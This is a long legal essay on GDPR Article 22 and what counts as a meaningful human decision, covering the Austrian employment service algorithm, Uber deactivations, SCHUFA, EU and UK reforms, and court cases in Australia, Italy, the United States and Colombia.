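The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and it considered the guidelines binding and clear. The authority had argued that appointments were getting shorter, so advisers would routinely adopt the computed value. The court reasoned that if advisers did so, the AMS might be failing to prevent misuse of the program, but the program itself would still be lawful.

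On that reasoning, an organisation can take its decisions out of Article 22 by writing the right instructions. What the reviewer actually did is then a matter for some other proceeding.

#### What the highest court changed

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the Court of Justice to rule on SCHUFA and annulled the 2020 judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the lower court that the general statutes on the AMS were a sufficient basis for processing the data as such. It disagreed about Article 22, holding that calculating the probability was already a decision if the result largely determined which group a person entered and so affected that person significantly.

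The advisers made the final decision, but that did not settle the question, because a bank also makes the final decision on a loan. The judges warned that separating the calculation from the decision might be purely formal. They accepted that training and instructions could show that advisers did not adopt the result without questioning it. Such evidence would mean that the grouping did not rest exclusively on the program, but the program could still have determined the outcome.

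Under the Austrian court's test, Article 22 may cover a decision even when a person played far more than a symbolic part in it. For example, an adviser might talk with a jobseeker for an hour, take careful notes and know she is allowed to depart from the software's estimate, but still put him in the low group because the estimate is low. The test shifts the question from whether a person was really involved to how much the software's result influenced that person. A test of decisive influence comes close to the "solely or predominantly" wording that the European Parliament had failed to get into the GDPR.

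Part of the Court of Justice's concern in the SCHUFA ruling also applied to the AMS, because a jobseeker would have had little right to an explanation of the program's logic unless its calculation counted as an automated decision. But it is reasonable to object to extending the ruling to the AMS, because the Court wanted to close a gap between two companies. At the AMS, one body held the data, ran the program and employed the advisers, so a jobseeker always knew whom to ask.

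The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back to the Federal Administrative Court because that court had not established how advisers would use the program, which other factors they would consider and how much those would count. If the program was decisive, the AMS needed a rule that authorised automated decisions and contained safeguards, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found no such provision in the statute on the employment service.

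#### The judgment of 1 September 2025

After the rehearing, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time relying on detailed facts. According to PPC Land, the court found that a personal interview always came before the assessment. The AMS trained its advisers to judge a person's prospects independently and to look for what the program missed, such as motivation, debts, housing and qualifications. The program recorded only three levels of education, so an adviser who asked about someone's training would often learn something the estimate could not reflect.

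Advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computed value, in PPC Land's translation, and the program could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification, and every regional office had someone who checked the program's plausibility when an adviser doubted it. The AMS also monitored advisers' changes so that it could step in if they accepted the results routinely. Jobseekers could take complaints to an ombudsperson in each office.

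The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt what a computer recommends. The court found that the AMS had taken sufficient precautions and saw no sign that advisers would let the program decide despite their instructions. This finding was partly a prediction, because the compulsory version had never run and the judges were assessing its rules and controls. Records from the pilot could in principle have shown how often advisers had departed from the estimate and in which cases.

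The victory was of little use to the AMS, which had had to delete all the data connected with the program. According to VOL.AT, the project has ended for good.

### What a reviewer has to know and be able to do

The facts of the two cases differ most in how much contact the reviewer had with the person. The AMS advisers met every jobseeker before the assessment, whereas Uber's drivers received a notice. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. Without it, the reviewer can do little except repeat the software's work more slowly or trust the result.

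The second difference was the reviewers' competence. The AMS could describe its staff training and what it covered, while Uber did not explain its reviewers' qualifications to the court. Both organisations said their staff had the authority to reject the software's suggestion, but the AMS could also show that it expected them to do so when it was wrong, and that their corrections would last. A duty to deviate from a wrong estimate is stronger evidence of a human decision than permission to do so, because a formal power to disagree is worth less if staff must justify disagreeing but not agreeing.

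These criteria are close to those that regulators use. In their joint guidelines on automated decisions, the European data protection authorities require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority went into more detail in draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, on which it consulted in 2025. The responses came out that June, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The draft covers the reviewers, the technology and its design, the work process, and how the organisation supervises it all. Time pressure or a confusing screen, for example, can make a review worthless.

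Most of what the Austrian court relied on fits those headings. Training concerns the reviewers, the protection of corrections concerns the design, the prior interview concerns the process, and monitoring concerns supervision. The clearest difference is in how interview length is treated. The Austrian authority had raised shorter appointments as early as 2020, and the court then set the point aside. PPC Land's account of the 2025 judgment includes no facts about how long interviews lasted. An adviser with ten minutes can meet every other requirement on paper and still have no realistic chance of forming her own view.

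Monitoring how often advisers change the program's grouping also doesn't show whether they are considering each case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office changes the grouping for 3 of every 100 jobseekers. The advisers may be approving results without checking them, or the estimates may be good and the other 97 may need no change. A better check would look at the people about whom the adviser learned something that the program doesn't use. If 20 of the 100 had serious debts or an addiction and the advisers moved none of them to a different group, the interviews were probably not affecting the results. Experiments on reviewers give some reason to expect this pattern.

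#### Who has to prove it

The courts also treated missing evidence differently. In Amsterdam, Uber had to show that its reviewers' involvement was real, and the court counted its silence about their qualifications against it. In Vienna, the court found no sign that advisers would follow the program blindly, and counted this in favour of the AMS. The AMS had supplied much more evidence than Uber, so both rulings may be right. But a court that looks for signs of rubber-stamping will find it less often than a court that requires proof of real review.

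The Amsterdam approach seems better for private companies. A dismissed driver cannot know who looked at the file or for how long, and the company can easily keep a record. The GDPR also requires controllers to show that they comply with its principles. A public body under binding guidelines perhaps deserves more initial trust, though the AMS guidelines were internal rules that the service could have rewritten.

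### A test of who decides, or of careful procedure

The criteria seem to answer the objection about who decides. They concern whether a person or the software settled the outcome, and the power to deviate matters only for that reason. An adviser who interviewed jobseekers kindly, explained the estimate and wrote down their objections, but could not change their group, would fail the courts' criteria because she would have given them a good procedure without a human decision.

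In *Austria* (2026), the legal scholar Matthias Zußner describes three ways an automated procedure could satisfy the Austrian constitution's requirement of a fair hearing. The person could make a statement beforehand, the system could stop and wait for a statement before carrying on, or the automated procedure could be suspended so that a human decides. Under the first two arrangements, the person has a hearing but no human decision-maker, and Article 22 would still apply.

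Yet much of the evidence that persuaded the Austrian court concerns procedure. Jobseekers get a hearing in the interview, can have their disagreement recorded and can contest the result with the ombudsperson. These features closely resemble the safeguards that Article 22 requires when it allows a fully automated decision. The court treated them as evidence that the decision was not fully automated, and therefore that Article 22 did not apply.

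In NEGZ's *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), slides on the case for a German public-sector body, the lawyer David Wagner suggests that a statute prescribing the training and the accessible remedy at each office would also have met the requirements of the exception for decisions authorised by law. The AMS could then have defended the same program as a lawful automated decision, with the same interviews and the same complaints desk. The jobseeker's experience would have been much the same whether the adviser or the program was called the decision-maker.

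One can reconcile these readings by treating the procedural facts as the courts' evidence of who decided, much as a signature is evidence that someone has read a contract. Nobody can observe whether an adviser weighed a case or merely glanced at a number, but a court can find out whether she met the person, what she knew, what she was allowed to do and whether anyone noticed if she stopped using her own judgment. This interpretation seems to me the natural one for the Austrian judgments, and it explains why missing evidence was so damaging to Uber.

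In Amsterdam, the finding that no person had really decided gave the drivers a right to an explanation, which was all they had asked for. A well-documented human review would have defeated that claim, even if the drivers still had not known why they lost their accounts. An organisation can therefore escape the duty to explain its software by improving its human review, which helps the people concerned only if the reviewers also give reasons.

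Austrian law also contains an older idea of a human decision, under which nobody needs to look at the individual case. Officials must approve formal decisions, and a decision without that approval is void. In 1980 the Constitutional Court considered decisions produced by a municipal computer centre. As Zußner explains, the judges required only that each decision be traceable to the will of the responsible body. The official in charge could approve the printouts or approve the program in advance, provided that the person operating the computer had no discretion. Legal scholars still disagree about how far this extends to machine learning, where the official cannot know when approving the system exactly how it will handle a case.

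By that standard, Uber's deactivations were also human decisions, since managers chose the software and answered for it. The standard ensures that an official or a manager is always responsible, whereas Article 22 requires someone with the power to decide otherwise to consider the particular person. The 1980 ruling treats the operator's lack of discretion as a safeguard because it keeps the result faithful to what the official approved, but under Article 22 that lack of discretion makes the decision solely automated.

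The 2025 Austrian judgment placed the AMS program outside Article 22 because of interviews, training and monitoring that the service had organised itself. If the service had later introduced the program and then shortened the interviews or stopped monitoring, a jobseeker would have had to notice the change and persuade a court that the program had become decisive. Until then, she could not have relied on Article 22 to demand the interview she had lost.

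## A ban on automated decisions or a right to review afterwards

If software decided alone, Article 22 applies, but the organisation has not necessarily broken the law. Lawyers have read the article either as a ban or as a right that people have to invoke. If it is a ban, an organisation acts unlawfully whenever its software makes an important decision alone, unless consent, a contract or a statute permits it. If it is a right, the software may make the decision, and anyone who objects can insist that a person review it.

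Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants in a year and 50 of them object. If Article 22 is a right that applicants must invoke, the lender owes those 50 a human decision and has treated the other 9,950 lawfully. If it is a ban and no exception applies, all 10,000 refusals are unlawful, and a data protection authority can act without a complaint. The choice between these readings matters most to applicants who never learn that software refused them, because they will not object.

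### How the Court of Justice came to read it as a ban

The wording of Article 22 suggests a right that people must invoke rather than a ban. Paragraph 1 gives people a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, and it is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, in the same section as the right to object. EU legislators wrote explicit bans elsewhere. Article 9 provides that the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and a directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit harmful decisions that software makes alone. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that Article 22 is a right to object.

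The structure of the article favours reading it as a ban. Recital 71 states that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three exceptional cases, which suggests that they are otherwise banned, not allowed until someone objects. Paragraph 3 also makes sense as a condition for lifting a ban, but makes little sense if paragraph 1 only lets people demand a human decision. In that case, the contract and consent exceptions would remove that power, and paragraph 3 would give most of it back by guaranteeing human intervention on request. Europe's data protection authorities adopted the ban reading in their joint guidelines.

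In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with them. It followed its Advocate General, the adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, and held that paragraph 1 lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that a breach "does not need to be invoked individually". It concluded that producing a score like OQ's is prohibited unless an exception applies and the controller also meets the requirements on safeguards and sensitive data.

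The judges did not discuss the other reading or the contrast with Article 9. They relied mainly on the article's purpose of guarding against discrimination and error, which fits a ban better. A refused applicant can rarely tell from the refusal that a model treats people from her district or of her origin worse, so a protection that starts only when she objects would miss many of the cases that worried the Court.

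### The argument from the exceptions

A ban on decisions without a person looks like a rule about who decides. The exceptions are the main reason to doubt it, and the doubt can be put as an argument:

1. If the article protected a claim to human judgement for its own sake, the claim would hold wherever the decision matters equally to the person.
2. A refused loan matters as much to the applicant when automation is necessary for the contract, or when a statute authorises it, yet software may then decide alone.
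3. In every excepted case the person keeps the chance to ask for human intervention, state a view and contest the decision.
4. The protections that legislators keep in every case are the best evidence of what they meant to secure.

On this argument, Article 22 guarantees a procedure. The lender example gives the argument considerable support. Once an exception applies, the 10,000 automated refusals are lawful, and the lender must provide a person for the 50 applicants who ask. The result would be nearly the same if Article 22 were a right that applicants had to invoke.

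Recital 71 strengthens the argument because its examples of automated decisions that a statute may authorise include monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. People accused of fraud would be expected to care a great deal about being judged by a person, so legislators who thought human judgement indispensable would hardly have chosen fraud as a case for automation. The recital also states that automated decisions should not concern a child. A concern with procedure explains that well, since a child is unlikely to contest a decision.

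The consent exception is weaker evidence than the others that the right is not about who decides. In some legal systems a defendant can waive trial by jury, and nobody concludes from this that the right to a jury was never about who decides. People can give up a claim to a human decision-maker for the same reasons they give up other claims, such as speed or embarrassment. The contract and statute exceptions are harder to explain this way, because someone else gives up the claim on the applicant's behalf.

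The reply is that an exception to a rule doesn't change the reason for the rule. Ambulances may exceed the speed limit, but the limit still exists for safety. Article 22 still requires a person to decide by default, and an organisation must justify removing that person, but not having staff decide. If legislators had wanted only to guarantee a procedure, they could have permitted automated decisions generally and attached the safeguards to all of them.

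This reply shows that the rule could be about who decides even though it has exceptions. It does not show that legislators valued a human decision for its own sake. They may have made it the default to prevent errors that no applicant would notice, which is roughly the Court's explanation. The article therefore makes human decision the norm, largely for reasons of accuracy and discrimination, and relies on procedural safeguards when an exception applies. How much of the norm is left depends on how easily organisations can use the exceptions.

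### When automation is "necessary" for a contract

Most private companies would like to use the contract exception, since it requires neither a statute nor the customer's agreement to automation. Read literally, it would almost never apply, because full automation must be necessary and a person could make nearly any decision about a loan or a job, only more slowly.

The authorities' joint guidelines are strict but stop short of that. They require the controller to show that no effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. They accept that volume can make human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and uses software to draw up a shortlist. In 2023 the Court of Justice read similar words in Article 6, the GDPR's list of legal grounds, just as strictly. In a case about Meta's personalised advertising, it held that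 processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative.

On this approach, a lender with 40 applications a day would probably fail to justify automated decisions, because two employees could read them all. A lender with 40,000 a day has a better case, though it would still have to explain why staff could not at least look at the refusals. Whether an applicant is entitled to a human decision then depends on the size of the business, which is hard to reconcile with a right that belongs to the applicant. The approach is easier to understand as a balance between the cost of human review and the risk of leaving it out.

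### The United Kingdom permits automated decisions with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the outcome.

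The old ban still applies to sensitive data. A decision based on data such as health or ethnic origin can be fully automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a reason and a substantial public interest also justifies it. Organisations also may not base fully automated decisions on the Act's new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes such as preventing crime.

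The British law addresses the objection about process. If the lender used no sensitive data, its 10,000 refusals would all be lawful in London, and 50 applicants would get a review. The duty to inform people partly makes up for the main weakness of a right that they must invoke, because the lender must still tell the other 9,950 that software made the decision. Applicants who object to being judged by a machine at all can ask for a person only after the machine has refused them.

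The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as having such involvement. In the EU, the courts decide that question, as in the cases described for Uber and the Austrian employment service.

### The Digital Omnibus and the word "only"

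On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change. Under its version of Article 22, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this in its position paper *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) as a move away from the "general ban". EDRi (2026) also objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

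Logically, "may only where" and "may not unless" are the same rule. The Commission's wording would still have outlawed every automated decision outside the three exceptions, unlike the British reform, and it left the safeguards in paragraph 3 unchanged. But courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and they might have read the conditions of a permission more broadly. The proposal also removed the word "right" from paragraph 1. That would have settled the old dispute in favour of a rule addressed to organisations, but it would also have let a company argue that individuals had no right of their own to enforce.

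The largest change was to the contract exception, under which automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. The lender with 40 applications a day could then probably do without its two employees, and the default that people make decisions would have little effect on any company that deals with customers under contract.

#### What the member states did with it

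The Council of the EU's first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), deleted the Commission's wording on 20 February. EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* as a step in the right direction. But the second draft brought back an amendment to Article 22 at the request of several governments, according to the Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

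According to the note, the new version preserves both the "prohibition with limited exemptions" and the "rights-based nature" of the article, so the governments did not choose between the two readings. The next draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in May, merges the first two paragraphs and gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions unless an exception applies.

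In the May draft, the Commission's idea about contracts moved into recital 38. Under that recital, the fact that a person could take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing", but if several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. The recital compares automated methods only with one another, whereas the test in the authorities' guidelines is whether any less intrusive method would be enough, including a human decision.

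A recital guides interpretation but cannot override an article, so a court could still require a lender to show some need for automation. In practice, most lenders would cite the recital, and a regulator would struggle to explain what need they still had to show. On this point, the member states have kept the form of the ban but accepted much of what the Commission wanted.

The package also affects the objection about process. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. Uber might have used that ground against the drivers who wanted to know why they had lost their accounts. The May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention", but its examples of abuse include requests made to harm a judicial procedure. A company being sued could try to stretch that example to cover a claimant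 who is gathering evidence.

The May wording may have changed again before the governments settled their position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that their ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October and agreed on a 179-page text two weeks later. Negotiations can begin only when the Parliament has its own position. By late October it had none, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

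### Platform workers and the rule without exceptions

The EU took the opposite course for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

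The rule has no exception for consent, contracts or other statutes. A platform would break it by letting software close a driver's account, even if the software detected fraud without error and the platform explained every finding and heard every driver. Only a human decision would satisfy the rule, so it is the clearest response to the objection about who decides. It also weakens the reply to the argument from the exceptions, because it shows how legislators write a rule when they are unwilling to give up the human decision in exchange for anything.

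Their reason could still be practical. A driver who loses an account loses income from that day and still has rent to pay during the three weeks before a review succeeds. Requiring a person to decide beforehand prevents a harm that the British model can only correct afterwards. But if legislators were concerned only about errors, they could have made platforms keep accounts open until a review was complete, and let software decide uncontested cases.

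The directive also gives workers separate rights over process. They can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. When a platform closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. A driver can therefore learn the reasons for a decision without first proving that no human really made it, which Uber's drivers had to prove under the GDPR.

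The directive does less to secure the human decision itself. Uber told the Dutch courts that two employees approved each deactivation, and it could say the same under the new rule. The directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects those employees from dismissal for doing so. A court can examine whether a platform has met these duties, but they do not set how long an employee must spend on a case or require her to speak to the driver. A national court may therefore again have to decide whether an employee who pressed a button made the decision.

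## Rulings that turn on who decides

Few laws require a human decision as explicitly as the Platform Work Directive does for people who work through apps. Courts elsewhere have had to decide cases on older grounds, such as what counts as an official decision or what an insurer promised in its policy. The absence of a human decision-maker does not always help the individual. In an Australian case, the tax office relied on it to avoid being bound by its own letter.

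### A tax letter that nobody decided on

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, took on the request, heard about the long divorce that Pintarich blamed for his late returns, and discussed a lump-sum payment with him. Pintarich asked for the arrangement in writing so he could take it to his bank.

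Celantano typed some information into a computer template, which generated a letter dated 8 December 2014. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it was sent. He had meant to arrange payment of the tax alone, about $822,000, and to consider the interest later. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office then refused to waive most of the interest, and by August 2015 it was asking for another $361,222.47.

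Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest by letter and could not decide the matter again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia rejected his appeal by two judges to one. The majority agreed with him that, according to the letter, the lump sum would discharge both the tax and the interest. But they held that the office had made no decision about the interest, because a decision needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000, and nobody else had considered the request.

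The majority admitted the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. They also refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on, because he had raised these points too late. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

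Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer had authority, whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Kerr reasoned that an official who dictates a letter and signs it without noticing a typing error has still made a decision, and he saw no difference when a template introduces the error. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. The bank had also lent money because of the letter, so he thought the ruling might put the tax office's interests above those of a third party.

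In the European cases, people point to the lack of a human decision-maker to undo a decision or to learn the reasons for it. Here the citizen wanted the computer's letter to stand, and he lost because a decision required a human mind. The tax office had set up the system that produced the letter. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, that system did not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation. A senior tax officer later called the refusal to waive the interest "a bad look", a remark quoted in the title of a tax law journal article, *'It is a bad look'*.

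Read literally, the majority's formula would mean that a fully automated system never makes a decision, so a person it refused might have no decision to challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a program's output as the agency's decision, and Kerr cited one on business names. The majority also accepted that the formula might not fit every legal question.

### Italian teachers posted by software

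Italy's education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts across the country after a large hiring plan in 2015. Some teachers ended up far from home although posts were free in the provinces they had asked for, and many went to court.

In September 2018 the regional administrative court for Lazio ruled for a group of these teachers. It held that software could never fully replace the assessment of a human official, even if the software became perfect. This is one of the purest objections any court has made to who decides, because improving the software would not answer it. But the court's supporting reasons concerned process. It feared that automation would make the teachers' rights to take part in the procedure and to receive reasons meaningless, and it wanted a named official in charge of each case.

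The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, took a different view in April 2019. Its judgment 2270 arose from a separate set of teachers' claims, not from an appeal against the Lazio ruling. The judges welcomed software for large, standardised procedures in which the data are certain and nothing is left to an official's discretion. In their view, officials exercise their judgement when they set the rules, which the program then applies. The teachers still won, because nobody could work out how the program had assigned the posts, and the judges held that this alone made the procedure unlawful.

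In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State dropped the restriction of algorithms to cases without discretion and set three conditions for their use. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, it must not be the only basis for the decision, and it must not discriminate. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*, a professional news summary, shows that the judges took the second condition almost word for word from Article 22. They explained that a person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The teachers won this case too, again mainly because the program was opaque. Legislators wrote the conditions into Italy's 2023 public procurement code.

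Maglione (2020), in *La Pubblica Amministrazione "al varco" dell'Industria 4.0*, describes an algorithm that was first "rejected" and then "rehabilitated", with stronger transparency as the remedy for its opacity. After the Lazio ruling, the ministry would have had to put officials back in charge of tens of thousands of postings, whereas the Council of State's rulings allowed it to keep the program if it published the rules and gave someone the power to correct the results.

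The condition that an algorithm may not decide alone preserves part of the Lazio court's view, but requiring a person to check results is much weaker than requiring a person to make the assessment. The condition also does not cover software that merely supports a human decision. In a later judgment quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025), the Council of State distinguished such software from algorithmic decisions and treated it as an ordinary office tool. An Italian authority can therefore expect the same argument that Uber and the Austrian employment service had over whether a person merely rubber-stamps the software's output.

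The teachers mainly wanted posts closer to home, and neither position matches that. A program that applied the ranking and their preferences correctly would have satisfied most of them.

### American insurers that promised clinicians

Two lawsuits in the United States depend on what health insurers told their customers. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans. After he broke his leg and ankle in 2022, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died, as Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

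His estate and other customers allege that the insurer relied on nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing them with similar patients. They also allege that employees risked dismissal if they departed from its results. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The company's policy documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" decide.

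According to the complaint against Cigna, a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches without opening the patients' files. They allegedly refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would judge whether treatment was medically necessary.

Both courts ruled in early 2025 on the insurers' requests to dismiss the claims, before anyone had proved the facts. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

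| Claim | What the court would have to examine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth: breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | Whether clinicians made the decisions, as the documents stated | Goes ahead |
| UnitedHealth: unjust enrichment | Which payments it owed to patients | Dismissed |
| UnitedHealth: insurance bad faith | Whether the refusals and the use of nH Predict were reasonable | Dismissed |
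| UnitedHealth: three claims under state statutes | Whether it used reasonable standards | Dismissed |
| Cigna: wrongful denial of benefits | Whether the plans covered the treatment | Dismissed |
| Cigna: breach of its duty to plan members | Whether PxDx replaced the promised medical director | Goes ahead for three of six plaintiffs |
| Cigna: unfair competition | Whether PxDx refused claims that California law reserves for a licensed physician | Goes ahead for three of six plaintiffs |

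In both cases, the claims about wrong refusals failed for reasons unrelated to whether the refusals were right. Federal Medicare law regulates which care the plans must cover and how they decide, and it displaces state law on those subjects. Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota therefore could not assess whether a refusal was reasonable. He could still compare UnitedHealth's conduct with the company's own documents, because that requires only ordinary contract law. The wrongful-denial claims against Cigna failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*.

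These rulings are weak evidence that American judges value a human decision for its own sake. The patients in Minnesota also challenged the accuracy of the refusals, alleging that over 90 per cent of those appealed were reversed, but federal law blocked all their arguments except the one about who decided. An insurer could apparently prevent such claims by rewriting a sentence in its policy.

In its *Letter from Defendants* (2025), UnitedHealth argued that the sentence about clinicians only follows a Medicare regulation, so federal law should displace the contract claims too. If that is right, clinicians' involvement is a public requirement rather than a marketing promise, which strengthens the principle but makes it harder for these patients to sue. Judge Tunheim refused to reconsider but limited the contract claims to breaches of the documents' terms.

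The Cigna ruling shows a limit of objecting to who decides. Three patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lost their right to sue over PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. If a person wrongly refused to pay for Kisting-Leung's ultrasound, objecting to the lack of a doctor's review does not help her. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

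#### What the courts allowed in 2026

The Minnesota case has since moved into the exchange of evidence. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage to the named patients, and UnitedHealth kept resisting requests. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce performance reviews and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover. Those records could matter a great deal because, Potter reports, the subsidiary that built the program set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days.

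The court refused the patients' request for the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines because none of these was relevant to the claim that clinicians did not make the decisions. The patients would have needed that material to challenge the program's accuracy. They may therefore win without anyone learning whether its estimates were accurate.

In August 2026 the parties argued over UnitedHealth's new defence that courts may not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposes it. The patients want compensation for having overpaid for their plans. They count a clinician's decision as part of what they bought, so the loss they claim would not depend on whether a given refusal was medically wrong. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add the defence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

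In July a federal appeals court in the west of the country held, in a related dispute, that Medicare law displaces a state-law suit over how UnitedHealth markets its plans, as Hilton (2026) reports in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*. The ruling does not bind the Minnesota court, but UnitedHealth will probably cite it, because a claim about a promise to customers is close to a claim about marketing. Georgetown Law's list of filings in the Minnesota case, which ran to 18 September, contained no ruling on whether the company broke its promise or whether the patients may sue as a class.

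### A Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with a case in which a human judge had used a chatbot. In January 2023 the judge, in Cartagena, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether the law exempts autistic children from such fees, and copied the answers into his judgment, which favoured the child.

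In judgment T-323 of August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a judge's use of a chatbot had violated due process. It held that AI may not replace a judge, because people have a right to a decision by the judge the law appoints, and that judge must reason about the evidence and the law. It found no violation, because the judge had reached his conclusion and worked out his reasons before he consulted the chatbot. The Court told judges to disclose any use of AI, check the answers and protect personal data. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which followed that December.

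The case depended on whether the judge had reached his decision before he asked his questions. If he had asked first and then agreed with the answers, he might have signed an identical text and the child would still have won, but on the Court's reasoning the judgment would have been open to challenge. Nobody outside his office could tell from the text alone which had happened. The duty to disclose partly solves this problem, but it relies on the honesty of the person whose independence is in doubt.

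### Arguments for a human decider

Apart from the Lazio and Colombian judges, these courts said little about why human judgement matters if a program would decide just as well. Legal theorists have offered reasons, and these cases are a fair test of them.

One argument is based on respect for the person judged. Someone facing a refusal or an accusation has her own view of the matter, and she is owed the attention of somebody who can understand it. A program may use every relevant fact without understanding what the result means to her. The French legislators of 1977 had a similar concern.

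The American patients' complaint fits the argument best, because the question was when a frail person could manage without care. But an insurer's doctor who refuses a claim in 1.2 seconds shows the patient no more respect than software does, and even a careful doctor may only read the file. The argument therefore requires much more than a human name on the refusal. It is weaker for the Italian teachers, because an official applying a ranking to tens of thousands of postings would have had no reason to consider any one teacher's life. Pintarich had received the officer's attention, in a conversation about his divorce and his debts, but the office did not stand by its letter.

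Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), written mainly about criminal justice, that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. Judging is an exercise of power, which equals can accept from one another because their positions could be reversed. A juror, for example, may one day be a defendant. A machine can never stand trial or lose its liberty, so its power over people cannot be reversed. The argument does not depend on accuracy, so it would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any jury.

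The argument suits the Colombian case because the judge in Cartagena, unlike ChatGPT, could have a sick child and need another judge's help. It also fits health insurance, since the doctor who refuses to pay for rehabilitation will probably grow old and need it. One objection is that the reversal is often theoretical, because a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to depend on the benefits she withholds from others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that it is enough for the same law to apply to her. But the people who write an automated rule are usually subject to it too. Tax officials pay tax and would receive the same letters. If that is enough, a program that applies such rules to everybody may satisfy the argument, unless the argument's defenders can explain why the person who applies the rule must be vulnerable, and not only the person who wrote it.

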